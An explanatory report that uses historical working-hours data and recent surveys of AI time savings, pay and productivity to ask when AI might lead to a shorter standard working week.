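# Forecasting when AI productivity gains turn into shorter working weeks

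## What a shorter working week means and how hours have changed since 1830

The working week is the number of hours people work for pay in seven days. In the mills and workshops of the early nineteenth century, it was often 70 hours or more over six days. In rich countries, a full-time week is now about 40 hours over five days. Most of that fall happened before 1950. Output per hour has kept rising since then, but the full-time week has hardly changed in several countries, including the United States.

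Artificial intelligence (AI) may raise labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Whether that will shorten the normal week again, and how soon, depends on several conditions. The tools have to save time at work. Workers, and not only owners, have to get a share of the saving, and they have to want some of it as free time rather than all of it as money. Employers, unions or legislatures then have to change the number of hours that counts as full-time. That last condition makes simple extrapolation risky, because the normal week has mostly fallen in steps. These cuts of several hours reached most workers in an industry or a country within a few years, with long flat stretches between them.

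### Actual, standard and statutory hours

The term "working week" can refer to three different measures, which can diverge. Actual hours are the hours people work, including overtime. The standard week is the normal full-time hours set by contracts, collective agreements or custom. Statutory hours are set by law, either as a maximum or as the point where overtime pay begins.

Labour statisticians wrote their first international guidelines on measuring hours in 1923 and revised them in 1962 and 2008. Under the current rules, which the economic historian Oisín Gilmore summarises in *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, actual hours include time on the task itself, travel between work sites, unavoidable interruptions and short rests such as coffee breaks. They exclude the commute, meal breaks, holidays and every kind of leave. The guidelines also recognise "normal hours", the hours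 above which overtime pay starts, and "usual hours", which add regular overtime. Historical records mix all three measures, often without labelling them.

The economist Leo Wolman was already complaining in *Hours of Work in American Industry* (1938) that people who collected statistics kept reporting actual hours as full-time hours. The full-time week is the schedule a workplace does not normally expect to exceed. Actual hours run above it when business is brisk and below it in a slump, and the two share a trend only over long periods. By 1935 the full-time week in American factories was about 42 hours by Wolman's figures, but factory workers in 1934 actually worked an average of 34.4 hours, according to a series reproduced in the economic historian Robert Whaples's survey of American working time. Most of that difference came from short-time working in the Depression and later disappeared.

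Legal limits on working hours can be far from the hours people work. South Korea introduced a 52-hour weekly limit in 2018, and its workers averaged 1,833 hours each in 2025 (*S. Korea's yearly working hours fall by 32 hours last year*, The Korea Times, 2026). That is about 35 hours a week, with holidays and part-time workers included in the average.

Campaigners for a shorter week usually want a shorter standard week. Here, a four-day week means about 32 hours over four days at full pay. A compressed week fits 40 hours into four days, so it doesn't reduce working hours. The distinction between standard hours and average actual hours also matters for forecasting, because the average can fall for years as more people take part-time jobs, even if full-time workers' hours don't change.

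Weekly hours are only one part of working time. Someone who works 40 hours a week works 2,000 hours a year with two weeks off and 1,840 with six. Lifetime hours also depend on schooling and retirement, so they can fall considerably while weekly hours stay the same.

The average also depends on who is counted. Hours per worker is total hours divided by the number of people with jobs, while hours per person is total hours divided by the whole population. If a household goes from one earner working 48 hours to two earners working 30 each, its hours per worker fall by more than a third, but its total paid work rises from 48 hours to 60. Something similar happened in the United States. In time diaries that Whaples cites, American men's paid work, including commuting and counting men without jobs in the average, fell from 51.6 hours a week in 1965 to 44.0 in 1981. Women's rose from 18.9 to 23.9,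 so the average for all adults fell only from about 35 hours to about 34.

### Where a productivity gain can go

Suppose an office of 100 people, each working 40 hours a week, processes 4,000 insurance claims a week, or one per person per hour. A new tool raises the rate to 1.25 claims an hour. The office could keep its hours and process 5,000 claims. If customers pay the old price for the extra 1,000, revenue rises by a quarter, and staff and owners divide the increase as higher pay and profit. If the firm has to cut its price to find the extra business, some or all of the gain goes to customers. The office could instead keep processing 4,000 claims with 80 people, in which case 20 lose their jobs or leave without being replaced. It could also process the same 4,000 claims by keeping all 100 people and cutting their week to 32 hours at the old weekly pay.

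The staff could also finish their claims in 32 hours, stay for 40, and keep the other eight hours as slack, which economists call on-the-job leisure. Statisticians would still record 40 hours worked and 4,000 claims processed, so measured productivity would not rise and the national accounts would not show the staff's gain.

Firms and whole economies mix these outcomes. How much of a productivity gain reaches workers depends on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If the labour share holds steady, pay per hour rises in line with output per hour, and workers can in principle take the gain as higher income or shorter hours. If the labour share falls, pay per hour rises more slowly than output per hour, so workers have a smaller gain to take as either.

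A worker's weekly output is output per hour multiplied by hours worked. If the working week falls from 40 hours to 32, a cut of 20%, output per hour has to rise by 25% to keep weekly output unchanged (40/32 = 1.25). If output per hour grows at a steady rate *g*, that takes ln(1.25)/ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 22 years at 1% a year, 11 years at 2% and 7.5 years at 3%. A cut to 36 hours needs an 11% rise, which takes a little over five years at 2%.

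Those figures assume that workers take every gain as shorter hours, so weekly pay, after inflation, would stay the same for the whole period. If workers took half of each year's gain as money, the waits would double, to about 45, 22 and 15 years.

The 1% case is the recent average for productivity growth in rich countries, the 2% case is roughly the current US rate, and 3% would need a clear acceleration from either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, measures productivity as real GDP per hour worked. According to the OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026), it grew by an average of 1% a year across member countries from 2019 to 2025, compared with 2% from 1995 to 2019. US growth slightly exceeded its long-run trend of 1.7 to 1.8% in 2023–25, and the OECD thinks AI may have played some part, because sectors central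 to its adoption led the gains. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*.

Industrial countries have already made a cut of the same size. The eight-hour day took people who had worked ten hours a day, six days a week, from 60 hours to 48. That is also a cut of one fifth, and it also needs 25% more output per hour to keep weekly output the same. The historical record can help show how long these countries took to make the cut, and whether they made it as productivity rose or all at once.

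### American factories since 1830

The longest national record of working hours is American. It covers factories, because factory owners set fixed hours and sometimes wrote them down. Its nineteenth-century figures come from two retrospective federal surveys. Joseph Weeks compiled one for the 1880 census, and the other, from 1893, is named after Senator Nelson Aldrich, whose committee requested it. The Weeks Report gives an average week of 69.1 hours in 1830, and the Aldrich Report gives 60.0 hours in 1890. Writers often quote the two figures as a single series, although they come from different surveys.

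Whaples sets the two side by side. Where they overlap they differ by between one and four hours, and the disagreement is about timing as much as level:

| Weekly hours | 1830 | 1840 | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 69.1 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | – |
| Aldrich | – | 68.4 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 60.0 |
| Difference | – | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | – |

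In Weeks's figures, the working week fell by seven hours between 1830 and 1860 and changed little afterwards. In Aldrich's, it grew slightly longer in the 1840s, then fell by six hours between 1850 and 1870. Both surveys rely on the records that survived, which came from firms that may not have been typical. Whaples accepts two conclusions from them, that the factory week was very long and that it shortened a good deal by 1890, and it would be hard to defend much more. The averages alone aren't enough to date the arrival of the ten-hour day to a given decade. Jeremy Atack and Fred Bateman provide some independent support for Weeks's 1880 figure. Using the original census returns, they found a week of 60.1 hours, close to his, with summer weeks about an hour and a half longer than winter ones.

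Factories were also a small part of American work. Most people farmed, and farm hours per worker probably rose, by 11 to 18% between 1800 and 1850 on one estimate in Whaples's survey. Another estimate puts annual hours across the whole economy about 10% higher at the end of the century than at the start, as people left seasonal farm work for year-round jobs. The end of slavery cut African Americans' annual hours per head by 26 to 35%, a larger reduction than any the shorter-hours movement won that century. The factory series is the best available record of the hours employers set, but a poor record of how much Americans worked.

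The records improve after 1890, which makes the decline easier to trace. The average full-time factory week fell by 4.8 hours over the 24 years to 1914, to 55.1 hours, and by another 4.3 hours over the next five years, to 50.8 in 1919. The change was more abrupt than these averages suggest. Wolman tabulated factory workers by the length of their full-time week and found that the share with a week of 48 hours or less rose from 11.8% in 1914 to 48.7% in 1919.

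Weekly hours then stopped falling. In 1929 the share of workers on 48 hours or less was 46.0%, and the average full-time week was 50.6 hours. Output per hour rose during the 1920s and business was good, but hardly any of the productivity gains went into shorter schedules. The next cut came during the Great Depression. Between 1933 and 1935, when the federal government's National Recovery Administration wrote codes of hours and pay for each industry, the prevailing factory week fell from roughly 50 hours to about 42.

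In some trades, hours fell in distinct steps. Hard-coal miners had a 60-hour week until 1903, a 54-hour week until 1916, a 48-hour week until 1937 and then a 35-hour week. The railways had a 60-hour week from 1890 until the First World War and a 48-hour week afterwards. Wolman calculated the railway figures by assuming a ten-hour day and then an eight-hour day, and thought the long flat stretches owed more to thin records than to real stability. A federal commission's figures for December 1917 imply an average railway week of 62.2 hours, with some men working 48 hours and others 72 or more. The dates on which agreements changed are reliable, but hours varied more between those dates than these figures show.

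No consistent series of weekly hours covers the whole twentieth century, and estimates for a single year can differ widely. For 1919, the Census of Manufactures gives 50.8 hours, while a manufacturing series compiled by an economist named Jones gives 46.1. Estimates of the wartime drop are much closer. Between 1914 and 1919, weekly hours fell by 4.3 in the Census series and by 4.0 in both the Jones series and a third series covering men who were not students. The trends diverge after 1919, with the Jones series rising back to 48.8 hours by 1924.

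After 1945 the American working week settled at around 40 hours. The series that Whaples considers perhaps the most representative is based on what individuals in all industries told census-takers. It falls from 43.3 hours in 1940 to 42.7 in 1950 and 39.2 in 1988, less than an hour a decade. The decline slowed even though incomes were still rising, and this has led to a long argument about how much free time people want as they get richer.

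### Fourteen countries since 1870

To see whether the American pattern is peculiar, one needs other countries measured in the same way. The standard source is Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, who assembled weekly hours for full-time production workers outside agriculture in eleven European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia. A selection of their figures:

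| Year | US | UK | Germany | France | Australia | 14-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 62.0 | 56.9 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 56.2 | 64.3 |
| 1900 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| 1913 | 58.3 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 | 57.0 |
| 1929 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| 1938 | 37.3 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 46.1 |
| 1950 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 45.4 |
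| 1970 | 38.8 | 42.0 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| 1990 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 38.9 |

The average working week fell by seven hours between 1870 and 1913 and by nine between 1913 and 1929. The contrast was sharpest in Britain, where the week shortened by less than an hour in the first period and by nine hours in the second. Gilmore attributes the sudden fall to laws that introduced the eight-hour day across most of the Western world right after the First World War. The cuts of the 1930s were much less widespread. Hours fell sharply in the United States and France but rose slightly in Germany and Britain, and by 1950 the American and French weeks had each regained at least five hours.

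After 1950, the European figures show a mostly gradual decline in weekly hours. Germany's working week shortened by about two hours a decade for forty years. Part of that smoothness comes from averaging, because national hours fall gradually when industries move to a five-day week in different years, even if each industry moves all at once. In Australia, by contrast, the working week was 39.6 hours in 1950, 1960 and 1970.

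The size of the nine-hour drop is uncertain because the figures at both ends have problems. *Working Hours of the World Unite?* (Huberman, 2004) supplies the pre-war estimates, which draw on establishment records that the US Department of Labor gathered around 1900. For some countries Huberman had no direct figure for 1913 and extended the trend of 1870 to 1900. If hours were already falling faster than that, the table puts some of the pre-war decline after the war. For the later figures, Huberman and Minns concede that some national authorities may have reported legal or standard hours and others actual hours. Many countries cluster at 48 hours in 1929, as they would if officials had simply reported the new legal week. Huberman and Minns respond that the series do depart from the legal norms, but they don't depart by much in that year. The drop could be off by two or three hours in either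 direction and still be the fastest in the record.

Gilmore's dataset is much broader, with about 4,300 observations from 120 countries or territories, all for manufacturing. Its decade averages show the same pattern. In Western Europe the week fell from 56 hours in the 1910s to 48 in the 1920s, stayed between 44 and 45 from the 1930s to the 1960s, and then fell to 38 in the 2000s. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand combined, it fell from 55 to 49 and then to 40 by the 1930s, and has stayed between 40 and 42 since. The agreement with Huberman and Minns is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gilmore uses Huberman's estimates for 1870 to 1900 where nothing better exists, and both rely on International Labour Organization yearbooks for later decades.

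There are very few data on working hours before 1870. Gilmore has two observations for Western Europe in the 1820s and 15 in the 1830s. The difference between the two averages, 65 and 77 hours, reflects which factories left records more than any lengthening of the working week. Most of the data are also for men.

Outside the West, weekly hours are higher and have gone longer without falling. Gilmore's average for South and Southeast Asia was 46 hours in both the 1950s and the 2000s. In the Middle East and North Africa it rose from 49 to about 54, though this is based on few observations. The world average has stayed at 44 or 45 hours since the 1970s, while global output per hour has grown a great deal.

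### Europe's holidays and the gap with America

In 1950 Americans worked fewer hours a year than most Europeans. Huberman and Minns give 2,008 hours for the United States, 2,045 for France, 2,112 for Britain and 2,372 for Germany. By 2000 the figures were 1,878 for the United States, 1,443 for France, 1,653 for Britain and 1,463 for Germany. Huberman and Minns estimate that American hours overtook European hours in the mid-1970s. An older calculation, which Whaples cites, has American hours level with the average of twelve Western European countries in 1979, at about 1,700, after falling 10.7% since 1950 while the European average fell 21.8%. Its American figure for 1950 is 100 hours lower than theirs, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain these estimates are.

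A good part of the European gain came as days off. German workers had 29 days of vacation and public holidays in 1950 and 42.5 in 2000, while Americans went from 18 to 20. The extra German days amount to roughly 108 hours a year, or two hours a week if spread evenly, but data on weekly hours don't include them. Huberman and Minns calculate that days off account for almost half of the difference between German and American annual hours in 2000, and the shorter week for only about 5%. They attribute the rest to differences in who works. Their annual figures after 1950 include the growing number of part-timers, and leaving them out, as they had for earlier years, would have added 161 hours to the Danish average in 2000.

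Huberman and Minns argue that the gap has a long history, and that European hours fell faster than those of the "New World" both before 1913 and after 1950. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, objects that their New World consists of three countries with little in common. Between 1870 and 1913 annual hours fell by 578 in Australia, 417 in the average European country and 196 in the United States, so the New World includes both the fastest and the slowest of these declines. The objection seems right, but American hours have still fallen much more slowly than European hours since 1950.

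Recent OECD estimates extend this record to 2025. *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), republishes the estimates through 2024. The Korea Times reports those for 2025, giving the United States and Japan as differences from Korea.

| Annual hours per worker | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
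| United States | 1,878 | 1,880 | 1,810 | 1,796 | 1,800 |
| United Kingdom | 1,617 | 1,526 | 1,492 | 1,512 | – |
| France | 1,645 | 1,542 | 1,528 | 1,491 | – |
| Germany | 1,573 | 1,465 | 1,425 | 1,331 | 1,332 |
| Japan | 2,031 | 1,821 | 1,733 | 1,617 | 1,598 |
| South Korea | – | – | 2,163 | 1,865 | 1,833 |

Since 1990 the average working year has become 21% shorter in Japan, 15% shorter in Germany and 4% shorter in the United States. In 2025 the average American worker worked 468 hours more than the average German worker, or nearly twelve 40-hour weeks. JILPT warns that countries compile these estimates differently and that the data suit comparisons over time within one country, not comparisons of level between countries. There is some reason for this caution, since for 1990 Huberman and Minns found one respected source with no gap between Germany and the United States and another with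 a gap of 300 hours. Still, the trends within each country are consistent with the differences in level.

Eurostat's *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025* (2026) reports that the actual working week in the European Union averaged 35.9 hours, down from 36.9 in 2015. The average includes part-time workers, which is why it is 31.9 hours in the Netherlands and 39.6 in Greece. The decline is slow, and there is no sign of it speeding up. Across the OECD, annual hours per worker fell by about 0.24% a year between 2023 and 2025, slightly less than the 0.27% a year between 1995 and 2019. Output per hour grew 2% a year in the earlier period, so roughly a seventh of the gain went into shorter hours. At 0.24% a year, going from a 40-hour week to a 32-hour week would take about 93 years.

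Even that slow decline has not come from cuts in the standard week. The OECD attributes the long downward trend in Europe to more people choosing part-time work, and the fall since the end of 2021 to fewer very long weeks and less overtime among full-time staff.

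## How much time AI saves at work and where that time goes

AI could speed up the slow decline in working hours only if it saves time at work. Several large surveys estimate that it saves between 1% and 2.2% of all working hours, and a larger share for people who use the tools. So far, there is little sign that the time saved has led to shorter hours or higher pay.

### What Korean workers did with the saved time

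A Korean survey is the most useful for this question because it covers output as well as time. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025 about generative AI, meaning software such as chatbots that produces text or code on request. Respondents gave their total weekly hours and their working hours excluding breaks and idle time. They also chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and estimated how much generative AI had changed the hours each one took.

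In the week before the survey, 37.4% of workers used generative AI for work, and it saved them an average of 3.8% of their working time. The average across all workers was 1.4%, counting non-users as saving nothing. In a 40-hour week, that is about an hour and a half for a user and 34 minutes for the average worker.

About half of the users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20%, and some said their work now took longer. Problem-solving and data analysis took 11.8% less time and preparing teaching materials 9.8% less, but physical coordination and handling customer complaints tended to take more. The task that saved a typical user the most time accounted for about 70% of their total savings. Savings were about one percentage point higher for every ten fewer years of experience.

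The 3.8% figure is probably imprecise. Suh and Oh also report savings of about 2.8% for users in professional jobs and 1.9% for users in administrative jobs, which they describe as the largest of any occupational group. An overall average can't be higher than the highest group average, so the figures must have been calculated on different bases.

Suh and Oh asked workers to rate their current output, taking their output before generative AI as 100. If people had used the saved time to produce more, those who saved the most time should have reported the largest increases. But the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, and it stayed near zero after adjusting for occupation, industry and personal characteristics. They conclude that workers take the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure. Many salaried workers have a roughly fixed amount of work to deliver, so finishing sooner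 gives them an easier day.

That conclusion seems right in direction but too strong. The same people guessed both measures, and random error in either one pulls the correlation towards zero. Users' average output could also have risen even if the correlation is zero. The direct measure of slack shows a smaller effect. Leisure on the job rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work, which is between a third and two-fifths of the time they saved. Some of the rest presumably went into other tasks.

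Workers valued the slack. Those who saved more time reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even when their output had not changed. The effect was small, about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5 for someone with the average saving. But it means some workers already have a little of the free time a shorter week would give them, without having bargained for it.

### American savings and how many people use AI

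The longest series on time savings comes from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They designed it to match the government's main household survey. They ask anyone who used generative AI for work in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. Their first estimate, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), was that users saved 5.4% of their work hours, which implied a 1.1% rise in productivity across the workforce.

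Generative AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024, 1.8% in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Over roughly the same period, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog.

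Dividing the 2.2% by the 39.2% gives a saving of about 5.5% per user, or two hours and 13 minutes of a 40-hour week, which is almost the same as the first estimate. Nearly all the growth in the total has therefore come from more people using the tools, although the tools improved a great deal in those eighteen months. Later adopters may have less use for AI than the early enthusiasts, which would hide some improvement among them.

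The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) allows a rough check on the estimate by Bick and colleagues, using a separate survey from March 2026. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% saved no time and 3% lost time. Taking the middle of each bracket, and five or six hours for the top one, gives an average saving of a little under two hours. About 38% of workers had used AI that week, so the saving comes to just under 2% of all hours worked, close to the Bick estimate.

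The writer Dror Poleg charted the same American data for twenty industries and found that workers report larger time savings where more of the job consists of handling information.

Estimates of how many Americans use AI at work range from a quarter to over a half, mostly because the questions differ:

- The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, and 81% of those users said it saved them time, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
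- The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming gave about 41% in November 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.
- Gallup polled 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI in their jobs, though only 28% did so daily or weekly. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.
- The Census Bureau found that 55% had used AI for at least one of eleven work tasks. Its definition of AI included machine learning and voice recognition as well as chatbots.

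For time savings, the most relevant measure is use in the past week, and just under 40% of workers used AI in that period. Adoption is lower among businesses, with Allen putting the share of American firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025.

Most of this use is still light. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did with generative AI. Adoption was above 20% in four out of five occupations but above 70% in only one in six, and no single task exceeded 70%. People doing nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI. Workers who start using it for one task tend to extend it to others, so use within each job may keep growing.

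### Danish payroll records

Establishing whether workers who save time go home earlier or earn more takes records of hours and pay, not surveys alone. In the best study of this kind, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants, journalists, teachers and office clerks. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked each response to monthly tax-authority records of that person's hours and earnings.

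They then compared the change in hours and pay among people who took up chatbots with the change among similar people who did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the differences were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2% on either hours or earnings. They also found no effect among daily users, workers who reported large gains, or workers whose employers had invested in the tools.

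In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. If workers had taken all of it as shorter recorded hours, the study would have detected the change, because it exceeds the 2% bound. A cut smaller than 2%, which is about 45 minutes in Denmark's usual 37-hour week, could have gone undetected.

Most of the saved time went back into work. About 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they had spent it on other job tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the chatbot had written or drawing up rules for its use. About 17% of users had taken on such new tasks where the employer encouraged chatbot use, compared with about 8% where it did not.

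This differs from the outcome in Korea, where slack seemed to absorb much of the gain. The researchers asked different questions in the two studies, and a Danish worker who moves on to another task and does it at a relaxed pace could fit both descriptions. There is no evidence from either country that people left work earlier.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, came into wide use. They are good evidence about chatbots but can't show how later tools have affected work.

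### Whether hours have fallen in exposed jobs

In more recent work, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey up to June 2026. They had three language models rate how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation at four stages, from the years before chatbots to the arrival of agents. They then tested whether hours, pay and employment had changed more in the occupations whose ratings rose most.

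Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the average week lengthened by 0.20 hours, or 12 minutes, for each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI, which is roughly the gap between a typical office job and a typical computer job. Across all occupations, average hours fell by about 14 minutes over the same period.

The rise in average hours in occupations more exposed to AI doesn't show that AI makes people work longer. These occupations also lost part-time posts, and the share of their workers on part-time hours fell by 0.74 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. If a full-timer works about 20 hours a week more than a part-timer, this change adds 0.15 hours to the average, or three-quarters of the increase. When Dominski and colleagues followed each occupation quarter by quarter, using the exposure score that applied at the time, they found an effect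 of 0.01 hours, with a margin of error of about ten minutes either way.

The clearest change was in the number of workers under 30, which fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of an occupation's exposure to AI, mostly in clerical and customer-service work. Total employment did not detectably change. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, so employers seem to have hired fewer of them rather than dismissed more. The study can't prove that AI was the cause, but the pattern fits offices needing fewer people for the same work and letting staff numbers fall while the remaining staff work the same hours.

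### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

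The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, adjusted for company-wide changes, and attributed a rise of about 46% to the tools. Other methods gave smaller estimates, and the exact size remains uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

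None of the gain went into shorter hours. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1 before the order. After they adopted AI, the time between their first and last recorded actions of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Weekend days with some activity doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.6 a month. The extra days explain at most a fifth of the rise in output, and the rest came from higher output per day.

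The 40 minutes are weak evidence of a longer working day, because every additional pull request or review leaves another timestamp, which tends to widen the gap between the first and last even if hours stay the same. Suppose a developer always works exactly eight hours and leaves *n* timestamps at random moments. The average gap between the first and last is 8 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) hours. With four timestamps that is 4.8 hours, close to the 4.7 hours in the company's records before the order. With five it is 5.3 hours, and with six it is 5.7. One or two extra timestamps a day would therefore produce the whole increase, and pull requests alone rose from 1.4 to 2.5 per active day.

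The rise in evening and night-time activity is harder to dismiss. Doubling the number of timestamps at every hour would leave the out-of-hours share at 7%, so some work probably did move into the evening. Automated tools running overnight might have caused the rise, but He and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they counted only actions that such tools do not perform.

At one company, some of the time that AI saved programmers became work for code reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and in response the company handed much of the checking to software. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company was keen on AI and set no limits on how much staff could spend on it, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

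### Why the measures disagree

In surveys, AI users report saving two hours a week each, while activity logs suggest slightly longer days and official hours have barely moved. These can all be true. Suppose AI tools save two hours a week for an analyst on a 40-hour contract. The analyst uses 45 minutes of that to work more slowly and the rest to write an extra report, which goes out at eight one evening. In a survey like the American one, the analyst would report saving two hours. The activity log would show a longer day because the report went out in the evening. The payroll record would still show 40 hours, because paid hours include slack and often miss unpaid evening work.

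Self-reported savings have other weaknesses. The American question concerns the time it would have taken to do "the same amount of work" without AI, but people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. That work may be useful, but doing it with AI doesn't free any time. Workers also tend to leave out the time their colleagues spend checking the result, and they can misjudge their own speed. He and colleagues cite early studies of code-completion tools in which developers felt positive about them while measured output changed little or not at all, and a field study in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. Controlled experiments on single coding tasks, however, have found speed-ups of 21 to 56%.

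These errors probably make the survey figures too high on balance, though the surveys also miss some savings. Someone whose employer has automated a process may not know that it uses AI, and someone whose agent works unattended may find it hard to estimate how long the job would have taken by hand.

Surveys published by companies that sell AI software deserve less weight. They often sample the vendor's own customers, and managers who chose a product have a reason to think well of it. Usage logs from AI companies can also mislead. Bick and colleagues compared their own survey with published logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely on which tasks people use AI for. The logs recorded what people typed but not their jobs, and more than 15% of the OpenAI conversations fell under editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations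 of only 2.4% of workers.

### Productivity, pay and the labour share

If the time savings are real and workers don't take all of them as slack, output per hour should eventually rise. US productivity rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at the same rate while total hours worked did not change. Quarterly figures are volatile, and this one was revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Growth over the full year was 2.4%, revised up from 2.1%.

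Recent productivity growth is good but not extraordinary by historical standards. It has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the past year.

Nobody has yet measured how much of the recent productivity growth is due to AI. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that economists and policymakers expect the boom in AI spending to produce significant gains. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) makes the most explicit attempt at attribution. It puts the time savings from its survey into a standard model of the economy and concludes that generative AI may have raised American productivity by up to 1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release. Productivity grew by 2.16% a year from the end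 of 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year in 2015–19. The extra growth adds up to about 1.8%, so by this estimate AI could account for as much as 70% of it.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the time people say they saved becomes extra output, while the Korean results suggest that much of it becomes slack. The timing is not proof either, because many other things changed after the pandemic. In the survey series, time savings have risen by about half a percentage point of all hours each year, so even if every saved hour went into production, they would account for only about 0.5 points of the latest 2.4% growth. This calculation would miss some effects of AI, including whatever fully automated systems produce without using anyone's time.

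Pay has not kept up with productivity. Real hourly compensation, meaning wages and benefits after consumer price inflation, grew by 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than a third as fast as output per hour. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because statisticians adjust pay and output with different price indices. That difference doesn't affect the labour share of output in the business sector outside farming, which was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, though AI may not be the cause.

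Studies of individual workers are consistent with this. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on Danish earnings, even in occupations where individual employers have wide freedom to set pay. A few users moved into higher-paying jobs, where their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average. In the American data, average hourly pay rose by about 2% per standard deviation of exposure, but the rise disappeared once Dominski and colleagues compared workers with the same characteristics, because the more exposed occupations had come to employ older and better-educated people.

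Pay growth may matter more than output growth for the length of the working week. Moving from a 40-hour week to a 32-hour week at full pay requires both hourly pay and output per hour to rise by 25%. If real hourly pay kept growing at 0.7% a year and workers took all of the gain as shorter hours, that would take 32 years, compared with a little over nine if pay grew as fast as productivity did last year.

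### Measured savings against a fifth of the week

A 32-hour standard would remove eight hours from a 40-hour week. The table compares the measured savings with those eight hours, assuming every user works a 40-hour week.

| Group | Hours saved | Time per 40-hour week | Share of the eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Korean workers, 2025 (Suh and Oh) | 1.4% | 34 minutes | 7% |
| Korean users, 2025 (Suh and Oh) | 3.8% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 19% |
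| Danish users in exposed jobs, 2024 (Humlum and Vestergaard) | 3% | 1 hour 12 minutes | 15% |
| All US workers, spring 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | 2.2% | 52 minutes | 11% |
| US users, spring 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | 5.5% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 28% |

Even the largest of these savings is about 27 minutes a day, which a longer lunch or an extra draft can easily use up. But according to the Census Bureau, about 6% of American workers save over four hours a week, enough for at least half a day off.

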